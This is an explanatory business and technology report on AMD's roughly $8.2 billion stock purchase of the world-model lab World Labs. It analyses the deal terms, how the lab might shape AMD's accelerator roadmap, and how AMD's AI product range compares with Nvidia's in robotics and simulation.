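# Why AMD bought World Labs, and what the purchase means for its competition with Nvidia

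## The purchase and the companies involved

World Labs is an artificial intelligence (AI) research company in San Francisco whose models generate and simulate three-dimensional scenes. In November 2026 the American chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) completed its purchase of the company for about $8.2 billion in AMD stock. AMD says it bought World Labs to learn how AI models are changing, so that it can design better chips and systems for them. Analysts and journalists have mostly attributed the purchase to AMD's rivalry with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They say Nvidia sells a fuller range of AI products and AMD is filling a gap in its own. Singal (2026), in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack*, expected the purchase to narrow Nvidia's lead only a little.

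The Straits Times' *Nvidia rival AMD to buy industry pioneer's AI start-up World Labs* (2026), a Bloomberg report from the day of the announcement, includes both explanations, and they can both be true. If AMD mainly wants to learn from the lab, the results should appear in hardware that reaches customers some years from now, but if it wants a wider range of products, they should appear sooner, as models that AMD can offer alongside its chips.

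### AMD, Nvidia and AI accelerators

AMD and Nvidia both supply AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. Neural networks need much the same kind of arithmetic, so data centres now use GPUs in large numbers.

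Besides accelerators, AMD makes central processors (CPUs), the main general-purpose chips in PCs and servers, as well as networking hardware and software. It has become a serious competitor to Intel, long the dominant supplier of CPUs, but in accelerators it remains "a distant second to Nvidia", according to The Straits Times. Investors still expect a lot from AMD, whose shares had nearly tripled in 2026 by the time of the announcement, giving it a market value of roughly $1 trillion. Nvidia was worth more than $5 trillion, although its shares had risen only about 22% over the same period.

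Accelerators do two different jobs, training and inference. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. The model repeatedly processes batches of data, and after each batch the training program measures how far the output is from what it should have been and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training a large model can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks, and they have to exchange results throughout. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer, an image or a scene. Each request takes much less computation, but there may be millions a day, so the operator cares most about the speed and cost of each one.

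In chip design, a workload is the pattern of calculation, memory use and communication that an AI task requires of the hardware. Of two models that need the same amount of arithmetic, one may keep a chip's arithmetic units busy while the other leaves them idle much of the time, waiting for data from memory. A designer who knows which kind of model customers will run can decide how much of the chip to devote to arithmetic, memory and links to other chips.

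A new accelerator takes years to get from first design to sale, so chipmakers plan several generations ahead in a roadmap, a schedule of future products with the main design choices for each. A roadmap therefore depends partly on predictions of which workloads customers will run several years later. AMD's explanation of the purchase starts from this problem. The company expects World Labs' researchers to improve those predictions, according to Gibson's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026), an article that closely follows AMD's announcement.

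The other explanation depends on the idea of an AI stack, meaning all the layers that a customer needs in order to run AI, from chips, networks and racks up through software to finished models and tools. When AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas, a Toronto company with technology for faster inference, it described its own stack. According to Evertiq's *AMD acquires Canadian AI chip startup Taalas* (2026), the layers were these:

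- Instinct GPUs, which are AMD's data-centre accelerators;
- EPYC CPUs for servers;
- Helios, a rack-scale system, in which a whole cabinet of processors, accelerators and networking works as one machine;
- ROCm, the software platform with which developers program AMD's GPUs, and the counterpart of Nvidia's CUDA.

Finished models are the layer above these, and that is the gap which a purchase of World Labs would help to fill.

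### World models and physical AI

World Labs builds world models rather than chatbots. People use the term "world model" loosely, but it broadly means a model that represents an environment and predicts how that environment looks or changes. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) contrasts world models with large language models like those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Language models learn from text, while world models learn from video and other data that show the three-dimensional world, with the aim of capturing how objects move, such as how a ball bounces.

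*Atlas* (2026), the post that introduced World Labs' newest model, describes models that generate, reconstruct and simulate worlds. Generation means making up a place from a written description or a picture. Reconstruction means producing a three-dimensional copy of a real place from photographs, and the model estimates whatever the photographs left out. Simulation adds time and action, so the model predicts what a robot's camera would see as the robot crosses the room, or how an object moves when the robot pushes it. World Labs uses the term "spatial intelligence" for the underlying ability to perceive, generate and reason about three-dimensional space.

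Much of the commercial interest in world models comes from physical AI, which acts in the physical world or simulates it, as in robots, self-driving cars and factory equipment. A robot can practise in a simulated kitchen without damaging real objects, and its developers can repeat the exercise with different objects or lighting as often as they like. Nvidia has built its own world models and works with companies that use them for driving, as Oreskovic notes, so AMD is entering a field where its rival is already active.

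### World Labs before the purchase

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in early 2024 with the researchers Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. Li is a professor at Stanford University and a former vice president at Google. She is best known for creating ImageNet, a very large database of images, about two decades ago. Researchers used it to train and test programs that recognise objects, and it helped establish deep learning, a method based on many-layered neural networks, which nearly all current AI uses.

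World Labs raised $230 million in initial funding led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures, according to Fortune's short profile *Fei-Fei Li*. In February 2026 it announced another $1 billion. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD on that round, named AMD, the design-software company Autodesk, Emerson Collective, Fidelity, Nvidia and the technology group Sea among the investors. AMD had also invested in an earlier round, the Series B, according to its *Investing in World Labs* (2026). Unless Nvidia had since sold its stake, it was a part-owner of the company its rival bought and would have received AMD shares in exchange.

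Despite this funding, World Labs had only about 70 employees when AMD agreed to buy it, The Straits Times reported. They included a team of robotics experts who had joined that summer from SceniX, a start-up that builds software for training robots in realistic virtual worlds. World Labs announced its purchase of SceniX on 21 July 2026, according to the dated posts in its *Research & Insights*, about two months before its own sale.

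World Labs has two main products. Marble, on general release since 12 November 2025, turns text, images, video or a rough layout into a 3D world that the user can edit and export (World Labs, 2025). Atlas takes one or more pictures of a place and generates the view from other camera positions. World Labs introduced it in September 2026 and released it more widely on 12 November.

Both have so far been more useful to artists and designers than talk of robots might suggest. After the sale closed, World Labs' home page presented Atlas chiefly as a creative tool for planning camera paths, preparing scenes for games and working in Blender, a popular 3D graphics program. Robotics is a newer line. AMD drew the same distinction in March 2026, when it wrote that world models speed up creative work today and that simulation could grow into robotics. World Labs' value as a physical AI company therefore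 depends largely on what it may do later.

### The terms

AMD and World Labs announced their agreement on 28 September 2026 and expected to complete the sale by the end of the year, subject to regulatory approval. The sale closed on 13 November, 46 days after the announcement, and AMD announced its completion on 16 November. It is AMD's second-largest acquisition, after that of the programmable-chip maker Xilinx, according to 张 (2026) in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

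AMD paid no cash for the company. At closing it issued 14,978,322 new shares of common stock to World Labs' former owners, a number that 张 takes from an amended Form 8-K, the form on which American listed companies report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Korean reporter 권 (2026), in *AMD, '월드랩스' 인수 완료…페이페이 리 앞세워 '피지컬 AI' 공략*, gives the same number and the same closing date, also from AMD's SEC disclosure. Dividing the price by the number of shares gives an implied value for each one:

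$8.2 billion ÷ 14,978,322 shares ≈ $547 per share

The result is only as exact as the rounded $8.2 billion, and it assumes that the new shares account for the whole price.

The sellers received roughly 0.9% of AMD, according to an estimate based on the company's accounts. For the second quarter of 2026, Verdict (2026) reported net income of $2.3 billion and diluted earnings of $1.38 per share, which implies about 1.67 billion shares. ("Diluted" means that the count includes shares AMD may yet have to issue, for example to employees.) A cruder estimate, dividing $8.2 billion by AMD's market value of about $1 trillion, gives 0.8%. It is lower because that market value implies a share price of about $600 rather than $547, but the $1 trillion figure is too rough for the difference to mean much.

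In either case, the purchase diluted existing shareholders only slightly. Someone who owned 1% of AMD before the closing owned about 0.99% after it. The dilution would have been greater at the start of 2026, when AMD's share price was so much lower that the same $8.2 billion would have required nearly three times as many new shares. The sellers took on more risk than they would have with cash, because the value of their shares rises or falls with AMD's stock price until they sell.

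It is hard to tell from AMD's share price what investors thought of the purchase, since a payment of under 1% of the company would be unlikely to move the price much. The shares barely moved in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement. They fell by more than 5% at one point on 16 November, when AMD announced that the purchase was complete, but chip stocks in general were falling that day, and 张 attributes the drop to that.

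### Li's new post and the team's work

Li, who headed the 70-person World Labs, is now an executive vice president of AMD and its chief scientist. She reports directly to Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, who decides what the company builds. Johnson and Mildenhall continue to lead the World Labs team with her, according to the statement that the lab published on the day of the announcement (World Labs, 2026).

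AMD plans for the team to continue its foundational model research and also work with AMD's engineers, so that what it learns about new models can influence future hardware, software and systems (Evertiq, *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs*, 2026; EconoTimes, *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*, 2026). The two tasks may well compete for such a small group's time, since researchers who advise chip designers have less time to work on the next version of Atlas.

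In its own statement, World Labs also promised "widely accessible open models" as part of an open system running from hardware to applications. Su was a little more guarded, telling Bloomberg Television that there would be both open and proprietary models and that she expected AMD to contribute more than it had. In the same broadcast, Li explained the sale by saying that the lab's need for computing power had grown with its ambitions. World Labs has kept its name and products for now, and its website still offered Atlas under the World Labs brand after the deal closed.

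## AMD's own case: learning from model builders what to design

AMD says it bought World Labs to forecast demand better. In its September announcement, which Gibson reproduces almost word for word, the company said that AI is spreading into reasoning, robotics, simulation and physical AI, and that these uses place more varied demands on hardware. World Labs builds some of the newer kinds of model, so its researchers should learn early what hardware those models need.

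This argument depends on how long it takes to make a chip, which the announcement does not mention. If engineers wait until a new kind of model is popular before designing a chip for it, the chip will arrive years late. They have a better chance of being on time if they see the model while researchers are still developing it. In *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*, Downing (2026) also presents the purchase as a way to bring knowledge of models into chip and system design.

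The Straits Times reported that Lisa Su made a broader case on Bloomberg Television. She said a company builds a better system when it understands more of that system "end to end", and that AMD wanted to combine Li's researchers with its own skills in hardware, software and systems.

### Why AMD expects demand to change

AI tasks can require very different things from a chip. A reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, may keep accelerators busy for minutes on one question. A robot needs its next movement within a fraction of a second, so its chip cannot wait to process many users' requests together, as chatbot operators do to save money. A developer training robots in simulation may run thousands of simulated rooms at once and not mind if any one is slow.

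Su and Li discussed robotics at the Conference on Robot Learning in November, shortly before the sale closed. According to 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, Su called physical AI, and robots in particular, an opportunity worth hundreds of billions of dollars over the next few years. Li said robot developers have to solve three problems: how a robot represents its surroundings, how it predicts the results of its actions, and how simulation can make up for scarce real-world data. She also said that the leading language and vision-language models (the latter take in images as well as text) and more specialised models have different strengths. If she is right, data centres will keep running several kinds of model, and AMD will have more to forecast.

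AMD sells chips, so Su's estimate of the market is hardly neutral. She also said that AMD had a fair-sized robotics research team but that its work in the field was still at an early stage. The argument for the purchase therefore rests far more on demand AMD expects than on business it already has.

There is better evidence that a model builder can influence a chip. AMD (2026) told investors in February that Meta had been an "early definition customer" for the MI450 series, AMD's accelerators planned for 2026. That presumably means Meta's engineers explained what they needed before the design was final. The two companies also worked together on Helios, AMD's rack-scale system. AMD got this advice without owning Meta.

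Unlike World Labs, Meta is an adviser that also expects to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several generations, so AMD can be fairly sure of selling what Meta asks for. World Labs has about 70 people and works on models that few customers yet run on a large scale. Its advice will be most useful if many other companies later want to run models like those it is developing now.

The lab's history suggests that this is hard to predict. In December 2024 it presented 3D worlds that people could explore in a web browser. In October 2025 it previewed RTFM, which generates video in real time as the user interacts with it, and in November 2026 it showed Atlas working in real time, according to the list of posts on World Labs' website. A finished 3D scene only has to be generated once, and the viewer's own computer can then display it, while a real-time model has to compute new frames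 for as long as someone is using it. A chip designer who asked the lab for advice in 2024 might have received different advice a year later, well before the chip was ready.

### What designers have to decide early

Four decisions are especially hard to reverse once a design is under way. One is the choice of number formats, which determine how many bits the chip uses for each number. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, 100 in an 8-bit format and 50 in a 4-bit format. Shorter numbers also need smaller multiplying circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. But shorter numbers are less precise, and some models tolerate the loss better than others. If designers leave out a format, software can still store numbers in it and convert them to a supported format before each calculation. This saves memory, but the arithmetic runs only as fast as it does in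 the supported format.

Memory is another. An accelerator's fastest memory sits beside the processor in the same package, and nobody can add more after manufacture. Its capacity limits how large a model one chip can hold, and its bandwidth, the amount of data it can deliver each second, limits how quickly the chip can work through that model. A simple formula gives the shortest time in which a chip can finish a task:

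time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ arithmetic speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

A hypothetical accelerator can do 10 quadrillion operations a second and read 20 terabytes a second from memory. To keep its arithmetic circuits fully occupied, it must do 500 operations on every byte it reads (10 quadrillion divided by 20 trillion). With a model that does only 50 operations per byte, it can use at most a tenth of its arithmetic speed. Its designers would have done better to give memory bandwidth some of the chip area and money they spent on arithmetic circuits. To know this, they would have needed a good idea of which models customers would run.

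Designers also have to choose the number and speed of the links between chips. A large model may need dozens of accelerators, which exchange partial results as they work. Helios connects 72 of them. The circuits for these links share the limited space along a chip's edges with the connections to memory, so a chip with faster links may have less memory bandwidth.

The last decision is how much of the chip to give to specialised circuits. A circuit built for one operation does it faster and with less energy than a general-purpose one, but it is wasted if new models stop using that operation. AMD's GPUs combine specialised circuits for the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on with more flexible ones for everything else. Taalas, which AMD agreed to buy a month before World Labs, makes much more specialised chips. Its chief executive, Ljubisa Bajic, told Verdict that its approach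 was "building the hardware around the model". The more specialised a chip is, the more its maker loses by guessing wrong about future models, so good forecasts may matter more to AMD now that it is buying Taalas.

Software can still change a lot after a chip has shipped. Programmers can rewrite kernels, the short programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, to read memory less often. They can combine several operations into one, divide a model differently among the chips, or move it to a shorter number format that the chip already supports. World Labs and AMD began with this kind of work in 2025, when, according to World Labs, they optimised the lab's training and inference on AMD GPUs. AMD announced that its agreement with Anthropic includes similar work, with Claude models helping to optimise workloads for Instinct GPUs and speed up the development of ROCm.

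Good software can bring a chip close to the limits in the formula above, but it cannot raise them. It can sometimes get around them by giving the chip less work.

### When World Labs could affect AMD's products

AMD has not said how long it takes to develop an accelerator, but its public plans show that the work starts early. At an event in June 2025, AMD (2025) presented Helios for 2026 and previewed a 2027 rack with the following generation of accelerators, the MI500 series. So the company had chosen the outlines of its 2027 products at least 18 months before they could go on sale. Su repeated the 2027 date for the MI500 in her CES keynote in January, according to Rev's transcript, *AMD at CES 2026* (2026).

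The detailed work takes longer than that. Once architects have decided what a chip should do, engineers write its logic, test it in simulation and lay out the circuits. The manufacturer then needs several months to produce the first samples, which engineers test, and they often have to correct the design before mass production. For a new high-end accelerator, three to four years from first plans to sale is a reasonable assumption. Google designed, built and installed its first AI accelerator in about 15 months, but that was a much simpler chip that did only inference and was made for Google's own data centres.

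The dates in the table below start from the closing in November 2026 and use assumed development times. AMD has not published any of these dates.

| What World Labs could influence | Assumed time needed | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Software for existing accelerators | A few months | 2027 |
| The design of a rack, using chips already planned | 18 to 24 months | Mid to late 2028 |
| A variant of a planned accelerator | About two years | Late 2028 |
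| A new accelerator design | Three to four years | Late 2029 to late 2030 |

World Labs almost certainly comes too late to change the main features of the MI500. If AMD keeps planning about one generation a year, the first accelerators the lab could influence from the start would be two or three generations after the MI500. The lab might still get smaller changes into the 2028 generation if parts of that design are undecided.

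AMD can shorten the wait by changing only part of a product. It builds its large accelerators from chiplets, smaller pieces of silicon joined in one package. In 2023, it made two versions of its MI300 accelerator, one with both CPU and GPU chiplets and one that replaced the CPU chiplets with more GPU chiplets. According to AMD, Meta's order begins with a custom version of the MI450. AMD could make a variant for simulation or robotics in the same way, though customers would have to order enough of them to pay for the work.

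AMD could also save time by changing its racks instead of its chips. The Helios system that Su showed at CES has 72 MI455X accelerators and 18 CPUs, Longport reported, or one CPU for every four accelerators. If World Labs found that robot simulation kept the CPUs busy while the accelerators sat idle, AMD could build a rack with more CPUs. It would still have to redesign the boards, power supply and cooling, so the change would take a year or two.

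The dates could be earlier if World Labs' advice reached AMD's chip architects before the sale. The two companies began working together in 2025, and three to four years from then is 2028 or 2029. Neither company has said the lab advised on future chips at that stage, and the work World Labs describes was on GPUs that already existed.

If the robotics market grows to hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years, as Su forecasts, AMD will have to compete for much of it with accelerators it designed before it owned World Labs. During those years the lab can help mainly through software and its own models.

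### What Li's team gains

For World Labs, the most obvious benefit is computing power. Li told Bloomberg that the lab's need for it had grown, and a rough calculation shows why that might worry even a well-funded start-up. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour to rent, which is only an assumed price, then a year's use of 10,000 of them costs:

10,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours × $2 ≈ $175 million

World Labs could have paid for that from the $1 billion it announced in February 2026, at least for a few years. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would cost about $1.75 billion a year, more than the lab's two announced funding rounds combined. AMD makes the accelerators and can supply them at cost, but it has not said how many the lab will get. When demand exceeds supply, every accelerator AMD gives its own researchers is one it cannot sell to a customer.

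Li's second reason is that hardware affects which ideas researchers can pursue. In the September announcement, she said that progress in AI needs close collaboration between people working on models, systems and computing, and that AMD would give her team more resources and "engineering depth". She went further at the robotics conference, saying that AI is compute and compute is AI, according to 凤凰网.

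The slogan has a good argument behind it. Researchers tend to develop the ideas that run fast on the machines they have, because they can test those ideas more often and on a larger scale. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this "the hardware lottery" in a 2020 essay, arguing that some ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. Neural networks progressed slowly for decades, until researchers began to train them on GPUs. Chips designed for more common models may therefore hold back a lab with an unusual one, and the lab can do little about that from outside the chipmaker.

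Li described the remedy to Bloomberg as a "flywheel" between software and hardware. Her researchers would build a model and find out what slows it down, and AMD's engineers would fix that, first in software and later in hardware. The researchers could then train a more ambitious model on the faster system and find new bottlenecks. A cycle that involves only software could take weeks or months, but one that needs a new chip would take years, so for some time the lab will probably gain more from AMD's programmers than from its chip designers.

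The same reasoning applies to any lab, whether or not a chipmaker owns it, and many leading AI companies rent or buy their accelerators from other companies. Those AI companies are large enough customers to get a chipmaker's attention, but a company of 70 people may not be.

### From insight to joint design

AMD described the purpose of the purchase a little differently once it owned the lab. In September, Su spoke of understanding how models are evolving and using "that insight" to develop hardware, software and systems. This mainly describes researchers passing information to chip designers. In November, she said AMD had to "optimize compute platforms and models together", Evertiq reported. That describes co-design, in which AMD also adjusts the models to suit the hardware.

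One sentence in a press release is limited evidence. Li had already talked about collaboration in both directions in September, and the November statement, which EconoTimes paraphrased, still included the original aim of letting model research guide AMD's infrastructure. Neither statement named a product that would change, a feature AMD would add or a date when customers should expect results. AMD may not know these details yet, and if it does, it has good reason to keep them from Nvidia.

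Co-design could produce results sooner, because researchers can alter a model in months to make better use of an existing chip. But if World Labs trains only on AMD's accelerators and shapes its models around them, AMD's designers may learn less from those models about what other customers need.

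## The analysts' case: matching Nvidia's full range of products

Outside analysts have said more about what AMD can now sell than about chip design. Shrish Pant, a director analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Singal that "AMD can't win just by selling cheaper chips". Pant thinks Nvidia won business customers by selling them an entire ecosystem. World Labs lets AMD do the same, offering everything from the hardware and the compiler (the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip) to finished models for physical AI.

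In the same article, Parv Sharma, a senior research analyst at Counterpoint Research, said he expects the purchase to help AMD narrow Nvidia's lead in software, and not only through ROCm. AMD could also have its own models and platforms for simulation and robotics, like Nvidia's Omniverse, Isaac, Cosmos and GR00T. Sharma thinks physical AI could become a market worth several trillion dollars.

Bloomberg gave a similar account in The Straits Times. It reported that Nvidia pioneered bundling equipment and services with AI chips so that customers could start quickly, and now uses bundling to reach customers beyond the cloud computing giants. AMD has been expanding its own line-up to sell more to data centre operators, its biggest source of revenue.

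This strategy can work even if World Labs' advice never reaches AMD's chip architects, but only if customers choose their accelerators partly for the software and models that come with them.

### How a full range wins customers

One reason to buy everything from one company is speed. In Axios' *Why Nvidia's main rival AMD is buying ZT Systems* (2024), Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein Research said AI customers wanted whole systems of hardware, chips, networking and software. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had written that the fastest way to get a large AI installation running was to buy one from Nvidia. If an operator writes off $1 billion of equipment over five years, each idle month wastes about $17 million, so a system that works on arrival can be worth a higher price.

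Another reason is that Nvidia's engineers can tune each tool for Nvidia's chips before they release it. Customers with other accelerators have to wait for someone to adapt it, which takes more work for some tools than for others. Developers usually write ordinary neural networks in PyTorch, a free library that runs on both CUDA and ROCm, and AMD supplies tools that convert much CUDA code automatically. Robot simulators are harder to move because they also rely on Nvidia's physics and graphics software. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, requires an Nvidia GPU with special circuits for tracing rays of light. The software gap that Sharma describes is therefore probably wider in robotics than in chatbots.

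Suppose a company builds robots that pick goods from warehouse shelves. It first needs a simulator to train them. *AMD acquires world model developer World Labs for $8.2B* (Deutscher, 2026) describes the usual method, in which an AI model pilots a virtual robot through sample tasks and learns by trial and error. The company chooses Nvidia's Isaac Sim because the engineers it hires already know the software, so it rents Nvidia GPUs to run it. To control the robot's arm, it takes Nvidia's GR00T, a model that has already learned many general movements, and trains it further on recordings of its own robot. Finally, it needs a computer inside the robot and picks Nvidia's Jetson because Nvidia has already optimized GR00T for it.

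Each of these choices is sensible, but together they make it expensive to leave. Two years later, AMD offers accelerators that would cut the company's computing bill of $5 million a year by a fifth, or $1 million. Six engineers, at $300,000 each, would need a year to move the simulations and training code:

6 × $300,000 ÷ $1 million a year = 1.8 years to recover the cost

The company would also have to test the robot's behaviour again, and by the time it had recovered its money Nvidia might have a better chip. A cloud company that spends $5 billion a year would save $1 billion with the same discount, and it could put 500 engineers on the work for $150 million. (These figures are only illustrative.)

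OpenAI agreed in 2025 to install at least six gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and Meta has since made an agreement of the same size. Both can write much of their own software. Ready-made tools and models matter more to smaller companies, so any customers World Labs wins for AMD will probably be robot makers, design studios and manufacturers rather than cloud giants.

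鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, relays a Reuters report that US Justice Department officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and inference processors. The inquiry has produced no finding against the company. But if some customers bought Nvidia's other products to secure their supply of chips, AMD cannot get the same result by buying a model lab.

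### AMD and Nvidia layer by layer

Sharma's four examples do different jobs:

- Omniverse is software for building detailed 3D simulations, such as a working copy of a factory, that engineers can share between design programs.
- Isaac is a set of tools for robot developers, built partly on Omniverse. Isaac Sim simulates the robot, its sensors and its surroundings, and Isaac Lab trains control models on many simulated robots at once.
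- Cosmos is a family of world models. They can continue a scene as video, or turn plain simulated footage into realistic footage with different lighting or weather, which gives developers more training data.
- GR00T is a family of models for controlling humanoid robots. It takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces the robot's movements.

AMD's column in the table below includes World Labs' products.

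| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | AMD's main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Rubin GPUs, Groq inference processors | Instinct GPUs; Taalas's inference chips once AMD adds them | Far fewer customers |
| Racks and networking | Vera Rubin NVL72, NVLink | Helios, UALink | Less experience with whole racks |
| Programming software | CUDA | ROCm | Fewer programs written for it |
| Simulation | Omniverse, Isaac | SceniX's robot-training software | No platform of similar breadth |
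| World models | Cosmos | Marble, Atlas | Little use in robotics so far |
| Robot control models | GR00T | A research project with an Italian university | No established product |
| Distribution of models | Hugging Face, if regulators approve | None of its own | The whole layer |

Nvidia has more experience than AMD with rack-scale systems. The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand* describes Vera Rubin as Nvidia's third generation of these systems, whereas Helios is AMD's first. The companies also connect their chips differently. NVLink is Nvidia's own technology, though Nvidia now lets some other chipmakers connect to it, while UALink is an open standard that AMD developed with other companies so that customers could combine equipment from several suppliers. A report by the market research firm IDC, which AMD hosts on its website,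 presented this openness as AMD's main alternative to proprietary platforms. Openness appeals to customers who worry about depending on Nvidia, but someone has to make the different suppliers' parts work together, a job Nvidia's customers mostly avoid.

World Labs helps AMD most with world models. Atlas can build a virtual copy of a factory or warehouse from a few photographs and simulate moving objects such as conveyor belts, Deutscher writes. It also supplies depth data, meaning data on how far away things are, for use in a robot's model. McCallion (2026) reports in *AMD to acquire another AI software firm, World Labs* that World Labs trained Atlas from the start on text, images, video and 3D data together. For a developer who needs many realistic rooms, Atlas may be more useful than a model that mainly produces video.

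But the warehouse company's simulator also has to calculate what happens when the gripper closes on a box. That depends on the box's weight, its friction and how much the cardboard gives, none of which photographs show directly. World Labs gained some expertise in this when it bought SceniX in July, but AMD has announced nothing comparable to Isaac. Developers can also convert Marble scenes and load them into Isaac Sim, so World Labs makes one part of Nvidia's range more useful while competing with another. The warehouse company could use Marble without buying anything from AMD.

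AMD had begun working on models for robots before it bought World Labs. It formed an alliance with the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia through Silo AI, a Finnish lab it acquired in 2024. AMD says the partners plan to build open-source world models and vision-language-action models, the same type as GR00T, and to write them for ROCm from the start. If World Labs' researchers join this work, AMD could fill two rows of the table at the same time.

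AMD is stronger in chips for robots, which the table leaves out. It owns Xilinx, whose field programmable gate arrays (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture) are common in robots. Deutscher notes that AMD also recently introduced the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series, which combines a CPU, a GPU and AI circuits in a heat-resistant package. So AMD can already sell the warehouse company a computer for its robot and accelerators for its data centre, but it lacks a widely used simulator and a control model to connect the two.

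Nvidia has also had time to sign up partners. In its results for the quarter to October 2025, it named Agility Robotics, Amazon Robotics, Caterpillar, Figure and Foxconn among the American manufacturing and robotics companies working with it. Developers at such companies have built up code and experience with Nvidia's tools. But the field is young, and few robot makers have settled on their methods for the next decade. AMD has a better chance of winning them now than it would after they had spent a few more years working with Isaac. That is probably the best argument for buying a lab before its models bring in much robotics business.

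### AMD's earlier acquisitions

AMD had been buying AI companies for three years before it bought World Labs. This table leaves out some smaller purchases and dates the rest by the month they were announced.

| Company | Announced | Price | What AMD gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod.ai | October 2023 | Not disclosed | Compilers and open-source AI software |
| Silo AI | July 2024 | About $665 million | Language models and AI services for businesses |
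| ZT Systems | August 2024 | $4.9 billion | Engineers who design servers and racks |
| Enosemi | May 2025 | Not disclosed | Optical networking |
| Taalas | August 2026 | Not disclosed | Specialised inference chips |
| World Labs | September 2026 | About $8.2 billion | World models |

Nod.ai was the main maintainer of several open-source projects for compiling AI models, its co-founder said in an announcement in Semiconductor Digest. Its software reduces the manual work of making a model run well on a particular chip. Enosemi brought expertise in sending data between chips as light, which AMD expects to carry more data with less power than traditional methods.

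ZT Systems is a useful precedent because AMD bought it mainly for its staff, planning to keep the system designers and sell ZT's American manufacturing business. "They really just want the 1,000 design engineers," Rasgon told Axios, adding that the bid was partly an admission that AMD was weak at designing whole systems. Ten months later AMD presented Helios, though its own engineers must have started on the design before ZT's staff could have contributed much. With World Labs, AMD has again paid for people who know a layer where it is weak, but research on new models is much less predictable than rack design.

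Taalas works at the other end of the stack, on chips. Its first, the HC1, permanently stores a whole language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in the silicon, according to Futurum Group's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. This avoids much of the data traffic between processor and memory, but the chip cannot switch to another base model. AMD intends to combine the technology with its GPUs.

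Other analysts had already read AMD's earlier purchases as an answer to Nvidia, as in CRN's *9 AMD Acquisitions Fueling Its AI Rivalry With Nvidia*. Before ZT had fully joined AMD, the research firm Forrester wrote that AMD was building end-to-end capabilities, from chips and systems to open-source software and models (*AMD Acquisitions Focus On Strengthening AI*). Forrester also pointed out that the purchases might not address shortages of manufacturing capacity. The same is true of the World Labs purchase, because AMD cannot sell more accelerators than its suppliers can make.

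The list supports the idea that AMD fills gaps by buying companies, but Pant's claim that World Labs turned AMD into a full-stack company seems too strong, because Forrester already saw models in AMD's range. Silo AI had about 300 scientists and engineers, according to a business partner quoted by AMD (2024). It had built Poro and Viking, open language models for European languages, and trained them on AMD GPUs in LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer. AMD's own researchers released Instella, a family of small language models, in 2025. World Labs added a different kind of model and a much better-known research team.

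Silo AI's engineers also helped companies such as Allianz, Philips and Unilever put AI into their products, which World Labs does not do. The warehouse company would probably want this kind of help as well as a good world model, because it has to adapt the model to its own robots and keep it working. World Labs' 70 people cannot give many customers that help and continue their research, so AMD would need Silo AI's engineers or outside partners to do it.

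### The comparison with Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026, Nvidia said it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. AMD announced its agreement with World Labs 25 days later. AMD was interested in World Labs before Nvidia's announcement, although *AMD's $8.2 billion World Labs deal is a direct answer* (2026), from the technology site TweakTown, presented the purchase as a reply to it.

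AMD and World Labs had worked together since 2025. Li appeared in AMD's keynote at the CES trade show in January 2026, McCallion reports, and AMD, already a shareholder, invested again the following month. News that Nvidia was close to buying Hugging Face came out only in late August (TechSpot, *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition*, 2026).

The dates do not show when AMD decided to buy the whole lab. A month is very little time to agree on an $8.2 billion purchase, but AMD already knew the company well as an investor and technical partner. Nvidia's announcement could have hurried the talks or made AMD willing to pay more. There may never be a public account of this, because companies usually publish the history of their negotiations in the documents for a stockholder vote, and AMD issued too few shares to need one.

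The two targets also do different things. World Labs makes models, and Hugging Face distributes other people's. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. A developer who wants to compare a dozen language models, download one and adapt it can do most of that on the site. Nvidia would gain a close relationship with these developers, and at the financial data company S&P Global Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, expected the purchase to diversify Nvidia's business. (Nvidia's price of $12,930,300,000 is 100,000 times 129,303, the number of the hugging-face emoji in the Unicode standard for text characters.)

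AMD could have answered this directly by buying or building another site for sharing models. Instead it still depends on Hugging Face, in which it invested in 2023 and whose software its engineers have helped adapt to AMD GPUs. An owner that favoured Nvidia could hurt AMD without shutting it out, for example by testing new models on Nvidia's chips first or recommending those chips to users by default. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has promised that the site will keep supporting other companies' accelerators and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. World Labs gives AMD no protection if Nvidia breaks that promise. AMD might even publish the lab's open models on Hugging Face, where many developers would look for them.

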